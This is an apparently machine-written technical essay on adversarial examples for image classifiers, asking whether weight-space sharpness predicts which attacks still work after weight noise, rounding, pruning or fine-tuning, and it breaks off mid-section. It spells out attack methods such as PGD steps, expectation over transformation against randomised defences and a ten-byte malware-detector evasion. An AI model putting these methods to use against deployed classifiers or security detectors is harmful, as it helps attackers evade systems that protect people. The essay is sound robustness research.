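# Does weight-space sharpness predict whether adversarial examples survive noise in a model's parameters?

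## What does it mean for an adversarial example to survive a change in the weights?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer on it. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier label a cat photograph "dog" by shifting every pixel in the right direction by an amount nobody would notice. The attacker works out these shifts for a model with one particular list of numbers, called its weights. The weights may later change because analog chips store them with errors, engineers round them to save memory, or developers train the released model further. Some adversarial examples survive such a change, meaning that they still cause the error, while others stop working.

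Sharpness might predict which adversarial examples will survive a change in the weights. It is roughly how much the loss at the attacked input rises when the weights are perturbed. Whether it predicts survival depends on what "survival" means, and some experiments that look alike measure quite different things.

### The classifier and the attack

A classifier with weights $\theta$ takes an input $x$ and computes a score, or logit, $z_i(\theta,x)$ for each class $i$. Its label $f_\theta(x)$ is the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

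$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_y(\theta,x),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This true-label loss is near zero when the correct label gets almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each number that goes into it. Training follows the gradient with respect to the weights and holds the inputs still. An attack follows the gradient with respect to the input and holds the weights still.

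Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input $x'$ as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original $x$ is at most some small $\epsilon$. For images the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. (Papers differ on whether the model must have classified $x$ correctly to begin with.)

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition based on the loss, which must rise by more than a threshold. With $k$ classes, a cross-entropy loss above $\log k$ guarantees an error, because the correct label then has probability below $1/k$ and some other label must have more. But errors can also occur at a lower loss. A ten-class model that gives the correct label probability 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50 makes an error at a loss of about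 0.8, far below $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. This matters for what follows because sharpness is a property of the loss, and the question is whether it predicts the survival of a wrong label.

The standard way to build an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It goes like this:

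1. Start at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the true-label loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

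In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right).$$

A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the end points of different runs were about as far apart as random points would be, and nearly at right angles to one another. A single image therefore has many distinct adversarial examples with nearly the same loss. The loss at the original weights can hardly be used to predict which of them will survive a change in the weights, so we would need some other property to do that.

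The attack above is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ and pushes the model towards it. In both cases the attacker tries to minimize an attack loss. For an untargeted attack this is $-L(\theta,x',y)$, the negative of the true-label loss, and for a targeted attack it is $L(\theta,x',t)$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call targeted attacks strictly harder. They also consider them more meaningful on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because an untargeted attack there can succeed through a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

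How comfortably an attack succeeds is its margin,

$$m(\theta,x') = z_t(\theta,x') - \max_{i\neq t} z_i(\theta,x'),$$

the lead of the attacker's label over its strongest rival. (In an untargeted attack, take the highest-scoring wrong label minus the correct one.) A positive margin means success. At zero the input sits on the decision boundary, where two labels tie. The attack of Carlini and Wagner has a setting, $\kappa$, for the margin it must reach before it stops. With $\kappa=0$, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, any slight further disturbance may undo the result.

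### Survival rate and attack success rate

Take one finished adversarial example $x'$ and leave it alone. Add random noise $v$ to the weights, run the noisy model on $x'$, and record whether the attack still works. Repeat with fresh noise. The survival rate is the share of draws on which it works:

$$S(x') = \Pr_{v}\left[f_{\theta+v}(x') = t\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta+v_k}(x') = t\right].$$

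For an untargeted attack, "$=t$" becomes "$\neq y$". With $K=100$ draws, the estimated rate for an example whose true rate is one half has a standard error of five percentage points, so detecting small differences between examples takes many draws.

The attack success rate runs the other way. It fixes one set of weights and counts over $n$ adversarial examples:

$$A(\theta+v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\theta+v}(x'_i) = t_i\right].$$

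The survival rate averaged over examples equals the attack success rate averaged over noise draws. But this average doesn't show how survival varies between examples, which is what we want to know here. An attack success rate of 50% under noise could mean that half the examples always survive and half never do, or that every example survives half the draws. Sharpness could predict which examples survive only in the first case, because in the second they all have the same survival rate. Most published experiments report the average.

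Noise also causes ordinary errors, which can be mistaken for successful attacks. If the noise is so heavy that a ten-class model guesses uniformly at random, an untargeted example "survives" 90% of the time and a targeted one 10%, regardless of the attack. One partial remedy is to count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, as *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) does. Another is to exclude models that the noise has damaged too much.

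Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) took that second approach in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, and their measure is the closest to the survival rate. To detect adversarial examples, they made 500 randomly altered copies of a classifier, kept only copies with at least 90% of its original accuracy, and recorded how often the label of one fixed input changed. For a targeted attack, one minus this label change rate is the survival rate over those copies. For an untargeted attack, it is a lower bound, because a switch from one wrong label to another counts as a change even though the attack still works.

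In one test, Wang and colleagues made copies of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced 0.3% of the weights in each copy with random values drawn to match each layer. Ordinary images changed label on 1.4% of the copies, FGSM examples on 11%, Carlini–Wagner examples on 17%, and examples from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, on 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the inputs' distance from the boundary, because the nearest inputs fall on the other side when the boundary moves. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results reasonably well, but it is evidently incomplete, because it fits their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, much less well. With 1% of the weights replaced, the Carlini–Wagner examples changed label on only 14% of the MNIST copies and the FGSM examples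 on 48%, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack also looks for small changes and FGSM could shift each pixel by 0.35 of the full range.

The kind of noise matters too. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) gives formulas for both common kinds. Fixed-size noise adds to every weight a random number with the same standard deviation $s$:

$$\theta_j \to \theta_j + \eta,\quad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2).$$

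Proportional noise multiplies instead:

$$\theta_j \to \eta\,\theta_j,\quad \eta\sim\mathcal N(1,s^2),$$

so that large weights move more and a weight of zero stays at zero.

In many networks, one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output. Fixed-size noise is then ten times smaller relative to the first layer and ten times larger relative to the second, so the same adversarial example can have a different survival rate on what is functionally the same classifier. Proportional noise does not have this problem. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise that imitates analog hardware. It scales the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights applied together), so small weights receive as much noise as large ones, but the noise grows or shrinks with the filter when the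 whole filter is rescaled.

### Keeping the attack fixed or attacking again

So far, the attacker has built $x'$ on $\theta$, and we have tested it unchanged on $\theta+v$. The attacker could instead rerun the attack from the start on $\theta+v$. Both experiments yield an "attack success rate under weight noise", so they are easy to confuse.

The fixed experiment measures how durable an attack is. The renewed one measures how robust a model is. Robustness is about the worst input within reach of whatever model is in use, which Carlini and colleagues write as the expected value of

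$$\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y).$$

The maximum is over inputs, so a new $\theta$ requires a new search. A defence's success against attacks that ignore it is therefore of very limited use as evidence that the defence works. Durability, though, concerns whether an existing adversarial example still works after the weights change, so the right experiment is to keep the example fixed and test it on the new weights.

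In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) built targeted Carlini–Wagner examples on a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy on them was close to zero. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights, accuracy on the same examples rose by as much as 69.7 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 84.0% to 83.3%. This shows that most of these attacks were fragile. Zhou and colleagues present it as a gain in the model's robustness, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because nobody attacked the noisy model.

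The examples were fragile because their margins were small. The 69.7 points came from attacks with the confidence setting $\kappa$ at zero, which stop as soon as they succeed. When Zhou and colleagues raised the setting, which increases the margin, a single noisy model did no better than the original. The noise and the classifier were the same, so the margin accounted for nearly all of the difference. Any test of sharpness therefore has to compare examples with similar margins, or it may only be measuring the margin indirectly.

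An attacker who expects noise can also prepare for it. The method, which Athalye and colleagues call expectation over transformation, replaces the gradient in PGD with an average over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_v\,L(\theta+v,x,y) \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta+v_k,x,y).$$

An attack method published in 2017 averages gradients over random draws, and later work used it against defences that randomise the model or its input. One of the defences it broke was stochastic activation pruning, which drops neurons at random and whose accuracy fell to 0% under the attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) averages 20 gradients at each step when it evaluates a randomised model. It also omits FAB, one of its usual attacks, because FAB returns inputs so near the decision boundary that a small variation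 in the classifier would probably stop them from being misclassified. An input built by averaging still counts as fixed if it stays the same for every draw, but the attacker has selected it for survival, so it should not be pooled with ordinary PGD examples.

Durability and robustness can come apart completely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports attacks that change ten bytes of a malicious file so that a detector passes it. They succeeded 90% of the time on the model they were built for and 35% on another model trained from a different random seed. Nothing about a new seed makes a detector harder to fool, and an attacker with access to the second model would presumably do about as well as on the first. (Retraining replaces every weight, so this is transfer to a different model and a much bigger change than weight noise.)

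### Where weights change, and the prediction

The error in an analog chip's weights has two parts, one that occurs once, when the chip stores the weights, and one that varies each time the chip uses them. With one-off noise, the survival rate is the share of chips on which an attack works, and with recurring noise it is the share of attempts that work. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, whether the noise was one-off or recurring made no difference to the attack success rate.

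Rounding is deterministic, so an example either survives a given rounding or does not. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) transferred examples between full-precision and rounded networks, and set $\kappa$ between 5 and 25 to make the Carlini–Wagner attacks more likely to transfer. Pruning, which deletes weights, need not be random either. *RaPA* (2025) retested adversarial examples after deleting the 0.5% of weights that mattered most to them, and found that the attacks relied heavily on a small subset of the weights.

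Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, matters most when someone wants an adversarial example to last. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial examples to recognise stolen models. These examples must survive fine-tuning and pruning but fail on models that others trained independently.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) links a flat loss to a durable attack, though it studies attacks that corrupt the training data of recommender systems rather than adversarial examples. It plots the attack loss around the weights of a surrogate, the model on which the attacker prepares the attack, and takes the smoother surface as a sign that the attack will still work when the victim's weights differ. The plot does not measure how many attacks survive. For adversarial examples, the corresponding prediction is that, among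 those built on the same model with the same $\epsilon$ and similar margins, the ones whose attack loss rises least when the weights are perturbed will have the highest survival rates under weight noise.

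## How is sharpness in weight space defined at an attacked input?

When an adversarial example $x'$ is held fixed, its attack loss is a function of the weights alone, $\ell(\theta)$. For a targeted attack, this is $L(\theta,x',t)$. The sharpness of $\ell$ could mean the largest rise that any small weight change can cause, or the average rise over random small changes, and the two can rank the same adversarial examples differently. Both also depend on what counts as a "small" change, which is harder to decide than which of the two to use.

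### Worst-case and average sharpness

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise inside a perturbation ball, the set of all weight changes $v$ up to some length $\rho$:

$$S_{\max}(x') = \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+v)-\ell(\theta).$$

Finding the maximum takes a search, much like PGD but over weights instead of pixels. Average sharpness needs no search. It is the mean rise over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every weight:

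$$S_{\text{avg}}(x') = \mathbb E_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I)}\left[\ell(\theta+v)\right]-\ell(\theta).$$

The survival rate uses the same noise, so one set of noisy models is enough to estimate both. But $\rho$ and $s$ are on different scales, because $s$ is the typical change in one weight and $\rho$ limits the total length of the change across all weights. In a network with ten million weights, noise of size $s$ has a total length of about $3{,}200\,s$.

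Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give formulas for both measures when the perturbations are very small. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the weights, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

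$$S_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H), \qquad S_{\max}\approx \begin{cases}\rho\,\|g\| & \text{if } g\neq 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H) & \text{at a minimum.}\end{cases}$$

Many papers report "the sharpness" as either the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, or the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$.

The gradient drops out of average-case sharpness because random noise goes uphill as often as downhill, but it dominates worst-case sharpness in a small ball. Most work on sharpness avoids this complication by measuring at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is about zero. Training shrinks the gradient of the loss averaged over the training set, but nothing forces the gradient to be zero for one altered image outside that set. So at an attacked input, worst-case sharpness in a small ball depends mostly on the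 gradient's norm, while the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian leave the gradient out.

Average sharpness can hide a fragile attack because decreases in loss cancel increases. Suppose a two-class model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.55, so the attack loss is 0.6. If half the noise draws raise the loss to 1.1 and half lower it to 0.1, average sharpness is zero. But a loss of 1.1 means a probability of 0.33, so the attack fails on half the draws. Average sharpness also doesn't distinguish how often the loss rises from how much it rises. An attack whose loss rises by 20 on 1% of draws, and is unchanged on the rest, has the same average sharpness as one whose loss rises by 0.2 on every draw, though the second may never fail.

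Worst-case sharpness doesn't measure how likely random noise is to point in the worst direction. Random noise in ten million weights has only about 1/3,200 of its length along any given direction, so a single very steep direction can make worst-case sharpness large while barely affecting whether the adversarial example survives. The largest eigenvalue has the same weakness.

### Relative sharpness and the last layer

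Relative sharpness covers a single layer with weights $w$. It multiplies the trace of that layer's Hessian by the squared size of its weights:

$$\kappa(w) = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_w).$$

Walter and colleagues use this form and credit it to *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019). It has a simple closed form for the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss. The rest of the network turns the input into a list of features $\phi$. Ignoring biases, the last layer computes the logits $z_j = w_j\cdot\phi$, and softmax turns these into probabilities $p_j$.

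1. The loss on label $t$ is $-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its gradient with respect to the weights of class $j$ is $(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=t])\,\phi$.
2. Only $p_j$ in this expression still depends on the weights. Differentiating it again with respect to the same weight $w_{ji}$ gives $p_j(1-p_j)\,\phi_i^2$.
3. The trace is the sum of these terms over all classes $j$ and features $i$. Multiplying it by $\|w\|^2$ gives

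$$\kappa(w) = \|w\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\|\phi\|^2 .$$

The middle factor measures how undecided the model is. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when all are equally likely, 0.5 when two classes have 50% each, and about 0.02 when one class has 99%. The feature factor is there because each weight multiplies a feature, so the same weight change moves the logits further when the features are large. The weight factor corrects for the scale of the layer and is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare adversarial examples on one model.

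The label $t$ disappears in step 2, so the last-layer Hessian at $x'$ is the same for the loss on the attacker's label as for the loss on the correct one. (An untargeted attacker minimises the negative of the true-label loss. This flips the sign of the Hessian and can reverse what sharpness predicts.) The gradient does depend on the label. If the model assigns 90% probability to the attacker's label and 10% to the correct one, the last-layer gradient of the true-label loss is nine times as long as that of the attack loss.

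The closed form also shows a problem with testing sharpness as a predictor. When only two classes have any real probability, the middle factor depends only on the margin. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.21 at 2 and 0.013 at 5. Last-layer relative sharpness is then a function of the margin multiplied by the squared feature length. We would learn very little from a correlation between sharpness and survival across adversarial examples with different margins, since we already know that the margin matters. Among examples with equal margins, sharpness mostly ranks them by $\|\phi(x')\|$.

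The full measure, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define, contains somewhat more information. It weights each block of the Hessian by the overlap between the corresponding rows of weights:

$$\kappa_{\text{full}}(w)=\sum_{j,k}\langle w_j,w_k\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{jk}).$$

Putting the last-layer Hessian into this formula gives

$$\kappa_{\text{full}}(w) = \|\phi\|^2\left(\sum_j p_j\|w_j\|^2-\Big\|\sum_j p_jw_j\Big\|^2\right).$$

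When two classes $t$ and $r$ are in contention, the bracket is $p_t\,p_r\,\|w_t-w_r\|^2$. The full measure is therefore lower when the attacker's label and its rival have similar weights, as "cat" and "dog" might, but the simplified measure doesn't account for this similarity. The simplified measure is an upper bound on the full one.

Walter and colleagues argue that one layer can stand in for the whole network if the network is built from linear layers and ReLUs (units that pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero). A ReLU adds no curvature, so all curvature comes from the loss and passes backwards through the layers. If the curvature is zero at the output, it is zero everywhere, but otherwise the earlier weights can amplify it a lot. In their estimates for one image classifier, relative sharpness was in the tens in the last layer and above a thousand four layers earlier.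 The argument also doesn't cover transformers, because attention adds curvature. Measuring sharpness in the last layer takes little compute, but I would treat the result as describing only that layer and not assume that it ranks examples as sharpness over the whole network would.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network at will without changing what the network computes. They use the rescaling from the previous section: multiply one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$. A ReLU passes the factor straight through, so the outputs stay the same, but the derivatives change. For two layers with Hessian traces $a$ and $b$, the chain rule gives a total trace of

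$$\frac{a}{\alpha^{2}}+\alpha^2\,b.$$

With $a=b=1$, the trace is 2 for the original weights and about 100 for $\alpha=10$. Dinh and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large and, in deeper networks, many eigenvalues at once. Rescaling also affects worst-case sharpness. If it shrinks the first layer's norm below $\rho$, the perturbation ball contains a change that sets the whole layer to zero, which makes the network produce the same output for every input.

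Their paper is about comparing trained networks, but the problem also affects comparisons between adversarial examples on a single network. Suppose example A has traces $a=4$ and $b=1$ in the two layers, and example B has $a=1$ and $b=3$. A is sharper, with a total of 5 against 4. Rescaling with $\alpha=2$ doesn't change the classifier, the inputs or their margins, but it raises B's total to 12.25 and leaves A's at 5, so B becomes the sharper one.

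This is a serious objection to using sharpness to predict generalisation, meaning how well a model does on new data, because the rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original. For predicting survival, whether the objection holds depends on the noise. Rescaling changes survival rates under fixed-size noise, as we saw, so a good predictor should change with them. The objection does hold under proportional noise, because a measure that changes with rescaling is wrong when survival rates stay the same.

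### Measures that survive rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, changes the shape of the perturbation ball so that large weights may move further than small ones:

$$\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}v\|\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+v)-\ell(\theta),\qquad T_\theta=\mathrm{diag}(|\theta_1|,\dots,|\theta_N|).$$

When we rescale the weights, the ball stretches by the same factors, so it contains the same set of functions and the maximum doesn't change. A weight of zero cannot move. Kwon and colleagues also give a version in which all the weights of a convolution filter share one scale, the filter's norm. In practice they add a small constant to every scale for stability, which makes the invariance approximate.

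Andriushchenko and colleagues define average adaptive sharpness using noise with standard deviation $s|\theta_j|$ on each weight, which is exactly the proportional noise of the previous section. This makes it the natural measure to test against survival under proportional noise, while plain average sharpness is the natural one for fixed-size noise. The filter version is close to the analog noise simulated by Jacobson and colleagues, which scales with the largest weight in each filter.

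The weight factor in relative sharpness compensates for rescaling. If we multiply the last layer's weights by $\alpha$ and divide the features by $\alpha$, the product of $\|w\|^2$ and $\|\phi\|^2$ stays the same. This fails when we rescale individual features by different amounts, because $\|w\|^2$ and $\|\phi\|^2$ then no longer change by opposite factors. Petzka and colleagues therefore first rescale every feature according to its variance over the data.

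Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, take the smallest trace that any rescaling of the layers can produce. For $D$ layers without biases, this minimum has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\min_{\alpha}\mathrm{Tr}\left(H_{\alpha(\theta)}\right)=D\left(\prod_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Tr}(H_d)\right)^{1/D}.$$

Examples A and B above score 4 and about 3.5, whatever $\alpha$ we start from. But the minimum for A occurs at a different rescaling from the minimum for B, so applying the formula to single examples compares them on two differently scaled copies of the network, which doesn't correspond to any physical noise. Also, because the formula multiplies the layers' terms together, one layer with almost no curvature brings the whole measure close to zero.

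| Measure | Same after rescaling whole layers? | Same after rescaling single neurons? | Same after multiplying all logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain worst-case or average sharpness, trace, largest eigenvalue | No | No | No |
| Adaptive sharpness, weight by weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative sharpness | Yes | Not for neurons that feed the measured layer, unless the features are standardised first | No |
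| Minimum sharpness | Yes | No | No |

The last column concerns a separate problem, which is that multiplying only the final layer by $\alpha>1$ makes the model more confident without changing any label. Walter and colleagues prove that relative sharpness and many similar measures go to zero as $\alpha$ grows, because the weight factor grows only as $\alpha^2$ while $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially. With two classes, a margin of 2 and $\alpha=5$, relative sharpness falls about ninetyfold. Their proof covers correctly classified inputs, but the same argument works for misclassified ones because the Hessian does not depend on the label. Under proportional noise, the survival rate stays the same because the noise in the final layer grows with its weights. One model may therefore have lower sharpness than another only because its logits are larger. To correct for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues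 follow earlier work and divide the logits by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss.

Transformers have further symmetries. Attention uses its query and key weights only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. Adaptive sharpness corrects only for rescaling. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness for transformers must first remove all of these symmetries. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) develops this idea in general by treating all weight settings related by a chosen group of symmetries as a single point and taking the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. The result is invariant under those symmetries by construction, but one must still choose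 how to measure distance on that space, which for our purposes amounts to choosing a noise model.

### One example, a batch and a dataset

Most published sharpness values are for a dataset or a batch, and they can't simply be carried over to single examples. The trace is the easy case, because the trace for a dataset is the mean of the traces for its examples. Ibayashi and colleagues give an exact formula for each example in a ReLU network:

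$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_{d}\left(\sum_{j}p_j\left\|\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial W_d}\right\|^2-\left\|\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial W_d}\right\|^2\right),\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $W_d$ are the weights of layer $d$. (They print the norms without the squares. That must be a slip, since their own rescaling rule for the trace requires them.) It takes one backward pass per class plus one more. For 1,000 inputs to a convolutional network, their implementation needed 0.33 seconds, against 21 for a direct calculation. The formula doesn't contain the label either, so what we found for the last layer holds for the trace of the whole ReLU network.

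The worst-case sharpness of a batch is at most the mean of its examples' individual values, and it can be far lower, because a single weight change has to raise the mean loss of the whole batch, while the search on one example can tailor the change to that example. If two examples have equal and opposite gradients, for instance, their mean gradient is zero, so the batch loss is flat to first order even though neither example's loss is. The same inequality holds for the largest eigenvalue. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore make the batch size $m$ part of the definition, and mostly use $m=256$. To predict which adversarial examples survive, we need $m=1$.

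### A warning from research on generalisation

Researchers have tested whether sharpness predicts generalisation far more often than whether it predicts anything about attacks, and the results on generalisation call for caution. Kwon and colleagues compared models that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The correlation between plain worst-case sharpness and the gap between training and test performance was 0.17. With adaptive sharpness it rose to 0.64, which seemed to show that sharpness predicts generalisation once its scaling is corrected.

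Andriushchenko and colleagues then tried adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern models, and it mostly failed:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not pick out the ones with the lowest error. On unusual images such as sketches, flatter models did consistently worse.
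- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ran from 45% to 95%.

They also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among the convolutional networks that shared the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. When they pooled the groups, the correlation was weak or had the wrong sign (0.30 and −0.36). Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter models, but whether that helped depended on the setting. For CLIP, a high learning rate was harmful, apparently because large steps destroyed useful features the model already had.

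These results about generalisation are not evidence about survival, which is much more directly connected to weight perturbations. But the same kind of confounding could easily occur. Differences in sharpness across models reflected differences in learning rate, and differences across adversarial examples could similarly reflect the attacks that produced them. If flat examples survive more often in a pool of PGD, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner examples, the reason may be only that some attacks aim for larger margins. The correlation therefore has to hold among examples from the same attack with the same settings.

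The choice of measure can also decide the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a simple linear predictor whose coefficients are each the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. The sum is a good guide to generalisation when few of the true coefficients differ from zero, while the largest is more suitable when most of them do. In their experiments, the trace and the largest eigenvalue could rank the trained models in opposite orders. A researcher who tries a dozen definitions of sharpness and reports the best one will therefore probably find a correlation.

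### Flat in the weights or flat in the input

Many papers on attacks use "flat" for something else. They hold the weights still and move the input:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta,x'+r,t)-L(\theta,x',t).$$

An attack that is flat in this sense keeps working when the image changes slightly, for instance through compression or camera noise, whereas flatness in the weights lets it survive small changes to the model. The two properties are different but related in one direction.

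The link comes from an identity that Petzka and colleagues use: a layer multiplies its weights by its input, so one can swap a change in the input for a change in the weights. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, with weights $W_1$. Shifting the input from $x'$ to $x'+r$ has the same effect on the output as leaving $x'$ alone and adding $W_1r\,x'^\top/\|x'\|^2$ to the weights. The length of that weight change is $\|W_1r\|/\|x'\|$. So if the loss rises little under every weight change up to length $\rho$, it also rises little under every input shift up to length $\rho\,\|x'\|/\|W_1\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector. Worst-case flatness in the weights therefore guarantees some flatness in the input. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the swap isn't generally possible there.)

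Miyagawa proves a similar result for flatness with the symmetries removed. It bounds the mean squared input gradient over the training data, and the bound again contains the stretch of the first layer and the length of the inputs. The theorem assumes square loss and a model that fits every training example exactly, so it does not cover inputs the model gets wrong. Walter and colleagues give a bound for single inputs under cross-entropy. Its main term grows with relative sharpness and with the square of the distance the input moves. But the bound assumes that the weight gradient is zero at that input, which is only approximately true of an attacked input, and only if the model is very confident of the label in the loss.

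A loss that is flat in the input can still be sharp in the weights. Suppose a network's features don't change under small shifts around $x'$, but its last layer gives two classes nearly equal probability. The loss is then perfectly flat in the input around $x'$. Yet $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ is about 0.5, so the last layer is sharp in the weights, and a small amount of weight noise can flip the label. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Kanai and others, which concluded that forcing a model to be smooth in its inputs during training often makes its loss less flat in the weights. An attack optimised to lie in a flat region of input space may therefore survive weight noise no better than an ordinary one.

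Input-space flatness also has a scaling problem, as Dinh and colleagues note. If we store pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the input gradient becomes 255 times smaller and the trace of the input Hessian about 65,000 times smaller, even though the images and predictions are the same.

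## How is the worst weight perturbation found?

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in attack loss inside the perturbation ball, and nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. The loss depends on millions of weights and has many local peaks, so researchers run a search and report the largest rise they find. Two people can therefore get different sharpness values for the same adversarial example, model and ball because one of them searched harder.

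For a fixed adversarial example $x'$ with attack loss $\ell$, the search tries to solve

$$v^*=\arg\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+v).$$

Finding the worst weight perturbation is called the inner maximisation because some training methods place it inside an outer minimisation over $\theta$, so that the loss is low even at the worst point near the trained weights.

Most of these methods search for weight changes that harm the model, so they maximise the true-label loss. On an attacked input, such a change makes an untargeted attack stronger. To find the change most likely to break the attack, the search has to minimise the true-label loss instead. The algorithms below work in either direction, but a sharpness value computed in one direction doesn't give the value in the other.

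### One step along the gradient

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. It needs an answer to the inner maximisation at every training step, so the answer has to be cheap. The derivation replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation:

1. For small $v$, $\ell(\theta+v)\approx\ell(\theta)+g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Only $g\cdot v$ depends on $v$.
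2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot v\le\|g\|\,\|v\|\le\rho\,\|g\|$.
3. Both inequalities become equalities when $v$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\rho$. The solution is therefore the radius times the normalised gradient:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

If the ball instead limits the change in each weight to $\rho$, the same argument gives $\hat v=\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is FGSM applied to weights rather than pixels.

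During training, Foret and colleagues compute a second gradient at $\theta+\hat v$ and use it to update $\theta$, so each update takes two backward passes instead of one. Measuring sharpness requires the loss at $\theta+\hat v$ but not the second gradient.

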